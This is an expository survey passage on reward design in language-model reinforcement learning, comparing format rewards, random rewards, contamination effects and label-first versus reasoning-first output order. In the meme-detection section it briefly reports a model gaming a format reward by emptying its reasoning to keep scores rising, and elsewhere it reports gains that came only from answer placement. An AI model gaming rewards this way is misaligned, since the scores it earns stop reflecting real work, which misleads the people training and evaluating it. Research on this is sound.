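Rewarding the model only for boxing an answer (last row) produced almost half the gain of rewarding correct answers, but rewarding it by coin toss, which provides no information, produced a larger gain than rewarding boxing. The gain must therefore come largely from something the model already had and that many kinds of update could bring out.

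Shao and colleagues identified one candidate explanation for the gain. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Of those solutions, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After 150 steps with the format reward, 93% of solutions contained code. The model had switched from plain language to code on 152 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on these rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. These problems account for 83 of the 110 correct answers it had gained overall, an increase of 22 percentage points. Some of that increase had disappeared by step 300.

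To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if the response did not contain the word "python". With this restriction, the format reward no longer improved the model, while a reward for correct answers still did. This is good evidence that the format reward had worked mainly by changing the model's style. However, the restriction also penalized the model's most accurate way of working, and the resulting loss could have hidden a small benefit from the format reward.

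The gains also depended heavily on the model. OLMo2-7B-SFT, from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code in 98% of its solutions but was more accurate without it. The format reward alone made this model worse, while the version that excluded Python improved it by 8.9 points. In both models, accuracy depended on whichever style of reasoning became more common during training, and the box itself mattered little.

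### Eliciting a style or teaching reasoning

*Eliciting* a skill means making the model use a method it already has but doesn't always choose, while teaching reasoning means making it solve problems it could not have solved by any method it already had. Both raise test scores, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. A simple check is whether changing the prompt raises accuracy by a similar amount. Shao and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, slightly more than the format reward achieved in 300 steps. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

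The original explanation for the coin-toss result was clipping, which limits repeated updates. Clipping has asymmetric effects, and Shao and colleagues argue that it favors behavior the model already gives a high probability. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability.

Others suspected that the model had seen the test problems during training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and attributed the unreliable results to this contamination. It also found that random and incorrect rewards barely helped the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model,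 and that the base model's starting accuracy had probably been underestimated. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this account. On AIME 2024, the format reward raised the score by 10.3 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the model's training data, none of the substitute rewards raised the score by more than 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

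Contamination doesn't explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that uninformative rewards can also help in uncontaminated settings. It also argues that clipping makes the model more confident, but that greater confidence alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint on strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. When an instruction to solve a math problem preceded the random tokens, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training included no actual problems and no correctness signal, so the instruction must have drawn out behavior that the updates could then reinforce.

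*Checking the Checkers* says the choice between these explanations is still open, because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. For format rewards, that uncertainty matters less than it may seem, because none of the explanations implies that rewarding a model for boxing its answers can teach it to reason. They all attribute the gain to something already in the starting model, whether a habit, a memorized answer or a dormant ability.

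### Gains that come from reading the answer

A reward can also raise the score without changing the answers. If the grading program looks for the answer only inside a box, it marks a correct answer outside the box as wrong. A model can then appear to improve just by learning to box its answers.

The size of this effect varies widely. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with released versions that others had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other fields. Grading programs copied from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. When Lyu graded the same outputs with a program that also recognized answers stated in the text, the gain was 4.0 points. So 82% of the original gain came from a change in where the models put their answers. The share was about 2% for one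 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different recipe, since its base model already put answers in the box when asked.

These models were trained on correct answers, so the study shows that a model can pick up a rewarded format even when nobody meant to reward it separately. The study also limits how much of the improvement in mathematics format can explain. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found a box in 96–97% of the readable answers both before and after training, so the box-only programs reported almost no false gain. However, on a benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably not seen, format may account for most of the remaining gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random, and the paper suggested that it had merely aligned its format.

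In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Such examples also show the model where to put its answer, so beating them is a sensible minimum for any claim that a format reward improves reasoning.

### Format and label rewards together

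Classification tasks usually combine the two rewards, and the order in which the model learns can matter. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect hateful memes in English and propaganda in Arabic memes. The model reasons inside tags, gives a label, and then explains it. The reward gave a weight of 0.35 each to a correct format and a correct label, and the other 0.30 to the explanation and the length of the reasoning.

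They compared reinforcement learning from the untuned model with reinforcement learning after SFT. The scores below are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms in each category and weights all categories equally.

| Training | Hateful memes (2 categories) | Arabic memes (4 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, prompted to reason | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| GRPO from the untuned model | 0.75 | 0.33 |
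| SFT only, best version | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.78–0.79 | 0.56–0.58 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a reward for reasoning length | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Without SFT, the Arabic model still classified 70.9% of the memes correctly. But two-thirds of the memes belonged to a single category, so a model could reach that accuracy while almost ignoring the rarer ones. Kmainasi and colleagues conclude that the output structure and the boundary between categories are hard to teach at the same time with reinforcement learning. Their results are consistent with this but don't isolate it, because the SFT examples taught the format and also supplied correct labels, explanations and, in some versions, reasoning. They did not report a run that first taught the format with uninformative labels, which would have separated the effect of learning the format from the effect of the other information.

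The model could also earn the format reward with little or no reasoning. On the Arabic memes, it shortened or emptied the reasoning between its tags, so outputs rapidly became shorter while the reward kept rising. Kmainasi and colleagues added a length reward, which is given in full for reasoning of at least 150 units and falls steeply below that, to 61% at 100 units and 14% at 50. This stopped the outputs from shrinking. Macro-F1 rose from 0.577 to 0.597 and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6%, but with only one random seed, neither difference is strong evidence. The length reward is also a format reward in a broad sense, since it depends on how long the reasoning is, regardless of what the words contribute.

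*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to read a principle, such as a preference for concise answers, and rank several responses by it. Format counted for 0.15 of the training reward and agreement with reference rankings for 0.85. Removing only the format reward lowered accuracy on the paper's own benchmark from 81.9% to 78.5%, with losses of 2 to 4 points in each of chat, code, safety and mathematics. The untrained model scored 71.3%, so most of the improvement from training remained without the format reward.

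Yu and colleagues point out that the accuracy reward already requires a readable format, and think that the explicit format reward probably makes training faster and more stable. Their format reward covered more than usual. Besides checking for valid structure and complete fields, it gave a bonus for substantial reasoning and checked that the scores agreed with the ranking. The model needs that reasoning, since its accuracy dropped to 73.9% when the researchers turned it off at test time. The 3.4 points therefore measure the combined effect of all these components, and the tags alone may have contributed very little.

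### Building the format into the check

Developers can also enforce a format without a separate reward by giving credit for a correct answer only if it is in the required place. Singh and colleagues mainly studied how much computation it takes to reward intermediate steps, but they also compared two answer checkers on mathematics problems. The strict checker accepted only boxed answers, while the lenient one took the last number in the text if there was no boxed answer.

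Some models trained with the lenient checker gradually stopped boxing their answers. Singh and colleagues counted this as drift when the lenient accuracy exceeded the strict accuracy by more than 10 points, which happened in up to 49 of the 408 evaluations in a study. When they retrained the affected configurations with the strict checker, they found no drift in 2,196 evaluations and no loss of accuracy. The problem was more extreme in the small GSM8K test, where tags disappeared from most outputs when the reward depended only on a leniently graded answer. When a format isn't rewarded, other updates can erode it as a side effect, even if the prompt asks for it.

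If the model almost never uses the required format at the start of training, a strict checker gives nearly every rollout a score of zero, and a correct answer in the wrong place gets the same score as a wrong one. A small separate format reward or a few SFT examples can get the model past this stage.

The same applies to a label at the start of an output. A moderation program can compare *violation* with the reviewers' verdict only if it can find the word, so the model has to learn to use the tag before its labels can be checked. Once the model uses the tag reliably, *violation* and *no violation* earn the same format reward, and only a reward that depends on checking the label can make the first guess more accurate.

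## Experiments on the order of label and reasoning

When a label moves from the end of an output to the start, the model can no longer use the written reasoning to choose the label, and the label's reward can no longer train that reasoning, except through side effects. Many experiments compare the accuracy of the two orders, but very few separate the effect of the order from the effect of the reward.

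### The same explanations in two orders

SFT involves no reward, so SFT experiments can isolate the effect of order. *GenCLS++* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a sentence before and after an edit and choose one of five labels for the editor's intent. The researchers picked this task because it seemed to need more reasoning than their other classification tasks. DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations for the training examples, and the researchers kept only those for examples that R1 labeled correctly in all three attempts. They then put the same material in different orders and trained a separate model on each.

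The columns below give the order that the prompt asked for at test time, which was not always the order used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, label first | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.95% | 30.54% |
| RL only | 53.33% | 62.28% |
| SFT, label first | 76.73% | 57.05% |
| SFT, reasoning first | 64.62% | 71.37% |
| SFT, reasoning first, then RL | 77.12% | 79.50% |
| SFT on labels alone | 76.60% | 69.81% |
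| SFT on labels alone, then RL | 85.86% | 85.64% |
| SFT on labels alone, SFT reasoning first, then RL | 0.43% | 84.04% |

When each SFT model answered in the order it was trained on, the label-first model scored 76.73% and the explanation-first model scored 71.37%. With 2,312 test examples, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although a second training run might have produced a different gap. The explanations seem to have added little, since the model trained only on labels scored 76.60% with the same label-first prompt. However, that model may have had more training examples, because the filter applied only to explanations.

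Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, ran a larger comparison on Chinese tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension. Averaged over five tasks, SFT with the label first beat SFT with the reasoning first by 6.8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 4.4 at 7 billion and 2.9 at 32 billion. Both orders did worse than SFT on labels alone. At 7 billion parameters, the averages were 88.5% for labels alone, 84.4% for label-first and 80.0% for reasoning-first.

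A 7-billion-parameter model sometimes answered correctly when it answered directly but incorrectly when it reasoned first. In the cases examined, most of these errors were misreadings of the text, not faults in logic. The model's reasoning tended to go through the whole passage even when one sentence was enough to settle the label, and this gave it more chances to misread something.

That can't explain why the label-first model also trailed the label-only one, because nothing written after a label can change it. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the training loss, which averages over all tokens, so a long explanation dilutes the contribution of a short label. The same dilution affects a label reward in GRPO. When the researchers made the label and the explanation separate outputs and averaged each one's loss over its own tokens, the model beat label-only training at every size, by 3.6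 points for the smallest model and 0.4 for the largest. Explanations can therefore help a model learn labels if they don't dominate the loss.

Asking for an explanation after the answer can also affect the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This gave higher accuracy than a plain request for an answer in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 19.8% to 28.7% on a school mathematics contest. Because the answer came before the justification, the improvement must have come from the instruction. They also trained ten models on justifications alone, with the answer masked out of the loss, and the models' direct answers improved in 91% of cases. Such side effects are possible in theory because the same weights produce both the answer and the justification. A label-first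 model may therefore differ from a label-only one for reasons unrelated to any reward.

### Which order the rewarded runs used

The second row of the *GenCLS++* table probably does not test the effect of rewarding an early label. After RL alone, the model scored 62.28% with the reasoning first and 53.33% with the label first. But He and colleagues describe only two prompts for RL, and neither asks for a label followed by an explanation. One asks for reasoning and then an answer, with rewards for both the format and the answer. The other asks for the answer alone, with a reward only for that. The run from the untuned model most likely used the reasoning-first prompt, because 62.28% is also their main result. If so, 53.33% is the score of the same model when asked to reverse the order it had practiced.

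In the last row, such a reversal lowered the model's score from 84.04% when it reasoned first to 0.43% when it was asked for the label first. Random guessing among five labels would score about 20%, so poor judgment alone can't explain the 0.43%. The model must almost never have produced a readable label in the requested place.

The best result, 85.86%, came from RL after SFT on labels alone. It is listed in the label-first column, but He and colleagues attribute it to letting the model answer without reasoning beforehand, which makes the label reward an ordinary outcome reward. The same model scored 85.64% when it reasoned first, a difference of only five test examples. RL also added less than the rise from 76.60% suggests, because the best label-only SFT model in the study had already reached 85.08% with a better-suited prompt.

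During RL, the explanations became steadily shorter. He and colleagues conclude that the model learned to drop unnecessary reasoning and that, for classification, answering directly is enough. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a detector of Arabic propaganda memes whose reasoning also became shorter as its reward rose. But shorter reasoning can still be useful. *Think or Not?* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that operates an Android phone from screenshots. When the model reasoned, its outputs were about half as long after GRPO as after SFT. The GRPO model scored 0.74 with reasoning and 0.58 without it.

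### Answering first under reinforcement learning

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not Think*, came closest to varying the order under RL. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about images, using GRPO with the same settings throughout. In one setup they prompted the models to reason and then answer, and in another to answer and then reason briefly, with the same format and accuracy rewards in both. In a third, they prompted for the answer alone and rewarded only an exact match.

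| Test | 2B: reasoning first | 2B: answer first | 2B: answer only | 7B: reasoning first | 7B: answer first | 7B: answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions (CVBench) | 70.36 | 73.65 | 76.76 | 80.36 | 81.61 | 80.67 |
| Visual puzzles like those in training (PuzzleVQA) | 52.50 | 64.70 | 70.85 | 66.60 | 80.45 | 80.65 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (AlgoPuzzleVQA) | 27.72 | 26.94 | 29.17 | 24.78 | 28.11 | 29.39 |
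| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 44.90 | 48.50 | 48.80 | 64.60 | 62.00 | 59.10 |
| Harder mathematics (MathVision) | 16.45 | 14.80 | 13.49 | 21.71 | 21.71 | 18.09 |

Answering first beat reasoning first in six of the ten comparisons, lost in three and tied in one. Its largest leads, 12 and 14 points, were on familiar puzzles. The accuracy reward also rose faster when the model answered first, in the runs whose training curves Li and colleagues plot. They take this as support for their hypothesis that reasoning before a checkable answer slows learning. The conference version of the paper, *To Think or Not To Think* (2025), limits the claim to "certain scenarios".

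The hypothesis is plausible, since when the rewarded answer comes after the reasoning, the model has to learn which of many long texts lead to good answers. But the experiment changed the length as well as the order, because only the answer-first prompt specified "brief" reasoning. On the spatial task, answer-first training took about a third less time, which suggests much shorter outputs. Standard GRPO gives the answer a larger share of the update when the output is shorter, so the answer might have improved faster for that reason alone.

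Some of the damage from reasoning first also occurs at test time. Li and colleagues took models trained to reason and inserted empty reasoning tags to force an immediate answer. This recovered part of the advantage of answer-only training. They conclude that the rest came from better learning during training.

On both mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with answer-first training than with answer-only training, by 2.9 and 3.6 points. The explanations came after the answers, so they could not help the model reach them, but the instruction to explain may have improved the answers, as in the experiments of Sin and colleagues. The rewards also differed, since answer-only training required the whole output to match the stored answer exactly.

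In another experiment, models could either reason first or answer directly, and each soon settled on one format. On mathematics, the smaller model stopped reasoning and the larger one always reasoned, which matched the format that worked better for each on MathVista. An outcome reward can therefore lead a model to settle on a format without a separate reward for an early answer.

Each of these outputs contains only one answer. They can show whether answering first makes that answer better or worse, but not whether rewarding an early label improves a later answer.

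### Guess, think, answer

An output with both an early label and a later answer is the subject of Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GTA*, short for Guess-Think-Answer. Their model classifies a text by writing a guess, then reasoning that can take the guess into account, then a final answer. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 outputs for a text, and GRPO computes their advantages from the usual sum of a format reward and a reward for the final answer.
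2. A mask removes the guess from the GRPO loss, so the advantages change only the tokens outside the guess.
3. The guess has its own cross-entropy loss, the standard loss in SFT, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A second mask limits this loss to the guess.
4. The program compares the gradients of the two losses. If their dot product is positive, meaning that they point in broadly the same direction, it adds the losses with equal weight. Otherwise it drops the cross-entropy loss for that step and keeps only the GRPO loss.

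In a step with conflicting gradients, the guess therefore gets no direct training at all, because the GRPO loss already leaves it out.

The guess never earns a reward. Cross-entropy trains the model toward the correct label even if none of its outputs contained that label, whereas a reward can only reinforce a correct label that the model wrote. If the model gives the correct label a 1% chance, cross-entropy raises that label's logit by 0.99 in every output. A reward has an effect only if at least one of the 16 outputs in a group contains the label, which happens in 15% of groups. If only the guess were rewarded, GRPO would raise the logit by about 0.04 on average.

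The results for Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Dataset | SFT | GRPO | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades of sentiment (SST-5) | 60.72% | 58.60% | 61.58% |
| Requests to a voice assistant (Amazon) | 91.96% | 90.82% | 92.47% |
| Emotions in tweets (Emotion) | 91.35% | 82.50% | 92.45% |
| News topics (BBC News) | 97.70% | 95.40% | 98.50% |

GTA also won all eight comparisons on two other small models. Across all twelve comparisons, it beat GRPO by an average of 6.1 points and SFT by 0.6. But SFT alone beat GRPO by 5.4 points, about nine-tenths of GTA's lead. Most of the gain over GRPO may therefore come from training on the correct labels rather than from writing a guess before the reasoning.

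Zeng and colleagues did not report the obvious control, GRPO after SFT on the same labels. They continued plain GRPO on the film reviews for 10,000 steps, about ten passes through the data, and it still didn't catch up. This rules out a simple lack of training time, but doesn't show how GRPO would have done after a supervised start. On edit intent, RL reached 62.28% from the untuned model and 85.86% after SFT on labels.

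One ablation comes closer to testing the effect of a rewarded early label. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the supervised training of the guess with RL, accuracy on the film reviews fell from 61.58% to 57.42%. Plain GRPO, without any guess, scored 58.60%, so the guess helped only when it was supervised. The 1.2-point difference between RL with the guess and RL without it is 26 reviews out of 2,210, too few to show that the guess did harm. Zeng and colleagues say that RL trained all the stages, but not whether a correct guess earned its own reward. If it did not, the ablation shows only that rewarding the final answer trained the guess poorly.

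RL can also beat SFT on classification. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter model learned to classify images from four examples per category. Across eleven datasets, SFT averaged 70.7%, GRPO with reasoning 81.3% and GRPO without reasoning 84.4%. Zeng and colleagues had between 1,225 and 16,000 training texts per dataset, which may be why cross-entropy worked so well for them.

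### Explaining before judging hateful memes

Moderators often want to know why a system flagged a post, so explaining before giving a verdict has practical appeal even if it lowers accuracy somewhat. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss on hateful memes by comparing a plain GRPO model with an SFT model. The GRPO model explained the meme and then gave a verdict, with rewards for the format and the verdict. The SFT model gave only a verdict. The scores below are macro-F1 for deciding whether a meme is hateful.

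| Dataset | 3B: SFT, verdict only | 3B: GRPO, explanation first | 7B: SFT, verdict only | 7B: GRPO, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatefulMemes | 71.9 | 63.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| MAMI | 77.9 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| PrideMM | 74.3 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 73.2 |

GRPO did worse in every row, although it started from a model trained with SFT on detailed labels, such as the type of attack. A lack of supervised labels is therefore a less plausible explanation for the gap than in *GTA*. But the comparison changes both the training method and the order, and Mei and colleagues report no GRPO model that gives its verdict first. Their SFT models provide the clearest evidence about order. When the prompt asked these models to explain before judging, the score on HatefulMemes dropped from 71.9 to 62.3 for the smaller model and from 75.0 to 74.5 for the larger one.

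Mei and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no reward is too weak to guide an explanation. With plain GRPO, explanations in the yes-or-no task averaged only 28 tokens. They then made three changes to the 7-billion-parameter model's training. Adding descriptions from a moderation manual to the initial SFT raised the HatefulMemes score from 74.5 to 75.8. Running RL on detailed categories before yes-or-no verdicts raised it to 78.4, with explanations almost twice as long. Adding a reward for verdicts that were both correct and confident given the explanation raised it to 81.1, well above verdict-only SFT.

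So explaining first doesn't necessarily give worse results. The initial SFT also had an unexpected effect. After SFT on yes-or-no labels, the model scored well at first (74.1), but it scored only 73.5 after the full RL procedure, about the same as with no initial SFT. With SFT on detailed labels and the manual, the score rose from 74.3 to 81.1. Training on the verdict first apparently did little for later reasoning, while training on the kind of attack and its target helped. These labels were used in SFT, not rewarded as early labels in RL, but the result suggests that labeling an intermediate property may be more useful than labeling the answer itself.

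### Tasks that favor each order

After training, models tend to do better with label-first or label-only output when they can recognize the answer from the input, as with sentiment, topic, edit intent and spatial relations. Reasoning first tends to work better when the answer depends on intermediate results. On MathVista's word problems, the 7-billion-parameter model of Li and colleagues scored 68.3% when it reasoned first, 64.0% when it answered first and 56.5% when it gave only an answer. Within MathVista, their 2-billion-parameter model benefited from reasoning first only on word problems.

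This fits an older argument about training small models on explanations from larger ones. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) found that an answer written after an explanation depends heavily on it, so even a minor error in the explanation can make the answer wrong, while an answer written first avoids this problem. The drawback, according to the survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), is that the model can no longer break the problem into parts before answering. Visual puzzles only partly fit this explanation, because they seem to need reasoning, yet answering first worked better on them. Li and colleagues suggest that the puzzles require visual reasoning, which the model may do badly in words.

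The better order also depends on what the model has already learned. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B classified all four of Zeng and colleagues' datasets more accurately with its thinking mode on, improving from 80.4% to 90.0% on BBC News. After SFT on labels, it reached 97.7% without any reasoning. Shi and colleagues saw the same reversal in their 32-billion-parameter model, where putting the reasoning first was 1.8 points better before training and 3.7 points worse after training with their most successful method. Reasoning may make up for not knowing how a dataset's labels work, and SFT removes much of that need.

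Even without training, the effect of order varies by model. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), changing the order of the request made a significant difference for GPT-4 on three of five datasets, mostly in favor of predicting first, but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. Most of the trained models in the experiments in this section have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the penalty for reasoning first usually shrank as models got larger, so the results may not carry over to today's largest models.

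### An experiment that would isolate the early reward

None of these studies compares a rewarded early label with the same label unrewarded, or with the same reward later in the output. Alibaba trained its answer-first safety filter mainly with SFT, so the ablation of YuFeng-XGuard can't fill the gap either. A clean experiment would use one model, one dataset and one compute budget, and every output would contain a label, some reasoning and a final answer. Only the position of the label and the destination of its reward would change, which gives six versions:

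| Label reward | Label before the reasoning | Label after the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the final answer earns reward | Only the final answer earns reward |
| Added to the total for the whole output | Should teach the label and add noise to the reasoning | Should teach the label and the reasoning |
| Applied only to the label's own tokens | Should teach the label without that noise | Should teach the label but not the reasoning that led to it |

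The reward for the final answer would reach every token in all six conditions. Comparing the columns in the first row would measure the effect of order alone, and comparing the rows within each column would measure the effect of adding a label reward. If that effect differed between the columns, the position of the rewarded label would matter. The zero-gradient result predicts a large difference between the last two rows when the label comes after the reasoning, and a smaller one, due mostly to noise, when it comes before.

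The label should be an intermediate property, because a label that repeats the answer would add almost nothing when it comes after the reasoning. In the moderation example, the label could be the rule that was broken, and the final answer could be the action to take. Repeating the experiment on a task that needs calculation would show whether the result depends on how easily the model can recognize the label.

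Both orders would need equal preparation, and He et al.'s method of rearranging the same SFT examples would provide it. Unequal preparation may have affected the results of *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of structural mechanics. After SFT on direct answers, its model could no longer finish a chain of thought, so it needed extra SFT before RL with reasoning. That extra SFT lowered direct-answer accuracy from 74.7% to 67.3%. After RL, the model scored 70.7% with reasoning and 76.0% without it, a gap smaller than the earlier drop. With 150 test problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 13.3 points in favor of answering directly to 2.7 points in favor of reasoning.

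The instructions should ask for the same amount of reasoning in every version, and the compute budget should count generated tokens, since runs with the same number of training steps can produce outputs of very different lengths. The program should also require label-first outputs to begin with the label, because otherwise the model could write some reasoning before it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that RL on direct answers can push a model back toward its thinking style, partly because the correct answers with the largest advantages looked more like thinking.

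At 85% accuracy, telling apart two models that differ by one percentage point would take a test set of about 10,000 examples, or fewer if the analysis pairs their answers to the same questions. Several training runs per version would show how much the result depends on the random seed. A seventh version could put the label first and train it with cross-entropy, as in *GTA*, to test whether a reward teaches the model anything about the label that ordinary supervision would not.

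## Reports from production classifiers that answer first

Companies that classify text at scale often put the label first so that their software can act on it immediately. Two Alibaba teams have described such classifiers, one a safety filter and the other a search system, and both tried reinforcement learning. Their reports show how early labels and rewards worked together in larger systems, though without the controls of a proper experiment.

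### Why operators want the label first

When a shopper searches Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, the system has to judge the relevance of hundreds of products. *TaoSR1* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that writing a chain of thought for each product in real time would take too much computation.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, measured how long a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters took to decide how to handle a request. For each request, the model chooses one of seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact or refusing. When it reasoned and then wrote out its decision as structured data, it typically generated about 540 tokens and took 8.89 seconds. A one-token decision without reasoning took 0.085 seconds. On 2,800 requests under familiar company policies, the slow method was right 93.46%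 of the time and the fast one 94.14%, and they detected no real difference. The fast method was also more repeatable, with 0.29% of its decisions changing after a restart of the same model, compared with 3.00% for the slow method.

Answering first also gives operators a score that doesn't depend on which chain of thought the model wrote. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Alibaba's safety filter, operators set a confidence threshold for each of 28 risk categories, and the filter blocks a text only if the probability of the first token it generates reaches that threshold. In one of Alibaba's examples, an operator has added a category for restricted goods, and a user asks for help advertising a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. The filter chooses the new category with a confidence of 0.67, so it would block the request at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

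Answering first lowers accuracy when the rules are new. Han and colleagues wrote a program that computed the right action from hidden rules, and used it to label 300 requests under policies the model had not seen. One-token decisions were right 70.7% of the time without reasoning, and reasoning first added 17.3 percentage points. Extra training on the boundaries between actions reduced the benefit of reasoning from 16.6 to 11.7 points, but this reduction was not stable when they reworded the test. Reasoning seems to matter most when a model has not yet learned how the labels work, as in the earlier experiments on order.

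Dong and colleagues' label-first model was also much more accurate than their reasoning-first model, at least after SFT, though still less accurate than a plain classifier. They blame errors that accumulate in the reasoning. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, report a similar advantage for cars and robots, which have to act within strict time limits. Their models performed better when they chose an action and then explained it than when they reasoned first or gave no reasoning. Lin and colleagues warn that the models differed in training as well as output order.

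Operators can also save time while still having the model compute before it gives the label. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a filter trained to compress a larger analysis into internal vectors, which it can turn back into readable reasoning on request. The filter ran 19.4 times as fast as its teacher model, which reasons in words, and was more accurate in most tests. The filter in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) performs a fixed amount of internal computation before it writes its safety labels.

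### A safety filter that dropped reinforcement learning

Alibaba trained its filter on 2.8 million examples, each with a category token followed by an explanation. For each example, SFT maximizes

$$\log P(\text{label} \mid \text{input}) + \log P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{label}, \text{input})$$

Alibaba argues that this sum guides the model toward labels that it can justify. The formula supports that claim only indirectly. The second term takes the label from the training example as given, so it can affect the model's choice of label only through the shared weights, as in the experiments of Sin and colleagues.

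In a separate experiment, Alibaba took a model trained by SFT on 2 million of the examples and trained it further with GRPO. The reward was 0.5 for the right verdict (safe or unsafe) plus 0.5 for the right category, minus 0.2 for a bad format. The comment about the street would fall under "threats and intimidation", which covers implicit threats. A rollout with that label would score 1, one with "cyberbullying" would score 0.5, and one with "safe" would score 0.

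Alibaba then tested both models in both orders. The table gives F1 scores:

| Test | Label first: SFT → SFT + GRPO | Explanation first: SFT → SFT + GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 78.54 → 79.75 | 78.39 → 79.84 |
| Model responses | 80.63 → 80.58 | 78.34 → 80.89 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 → 76.46 | 74.19 → 79.34 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.51 → 78.21 | 76.42 → 78.55 |
| Attacks, prompts | 93.66 → 93.79 | 92.47 → 94.09 |
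| Attacks, responses | 83.79 → 83.86 | 82.10 → 83.55 |
| Safe completion, prompts | 89.32 → 89.91 | 88.58 → 90.53 |
| Safe completion, responses | 53.87 → 54.93 | 53.17 → 54.76 |

After SFT, putting the label first scored higher on all eight tests. GRPO raised the explanation-first scores by an average of 2.2 points and the label-first scores by 0.4. After GRPO, explaining first scored higher on six of the eight tests, but its average lead was only about 0.2 points excluding the multilingual prompts.

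To interpret this, we need to know whether the model gave its reasoning or its label first during GRPO. Alibaba doesn't say outright, but it describes each rollout as containing an attribution and a label, in that order, and says it wanted the model to discover effective reasoning paths. A label reward can directly help the model do that only if the reasoning comes first.

The results fit that reading. If the rollouts explained first, the reward trained the explanation and the label together, and label-first answers could improve only through the shared weights. If the rollouts put the label first, the derivation would predict nearly the opposite. However, the SFT examples put the label first, so the explanation-first scores had more room to improve, and some of their gain may come from practice at explaining first. That effect is probably modest, since switching the order after SFT lowered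 scores by only 1.4 points on average, compared with about 20 for the label-first model in *GenCLS++*. The filter's model card, *YuFeng-XGuard-Reason*, includes a switch for reasoning first, so the SFT data may have covered both orders.

Alibaba sensibly released the SFT version because GRPO added little to label-first answers and explaining first was slower. But if the rollouts explained first, the experiment never rewarded an early label, so it can't show that rewarding one fails.

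The released model shows that a label-first filter can compete with other filters at scale. Its F1 averaged 82.8 on ten public tests of user prompts, compared with 79.4 for PolyGuard, the best competing filter. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of output order from that of the training data or other differences, but the individual scores suggest that the data caused the lead. On a test of harmless prompts that filters tend to block by mistake, Alibaba's filter scored 41.9 and PolyGuard 10.3. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 3.4 points to about 0.3. Alibaba had added training examples to prevent overblocking, which could explain the result regardless of output order.

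### A search system that has to confirm its first score

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, applied reinforcement learning to label-first outputs. Their 32-billion-parameter model rates, from 0 to 4, how well a page answers a search query. The first token is the score, so a ranking system can use it immediately. The model then writes a nine-step trace, with short boxed answers that a program can check, and gives the score again.

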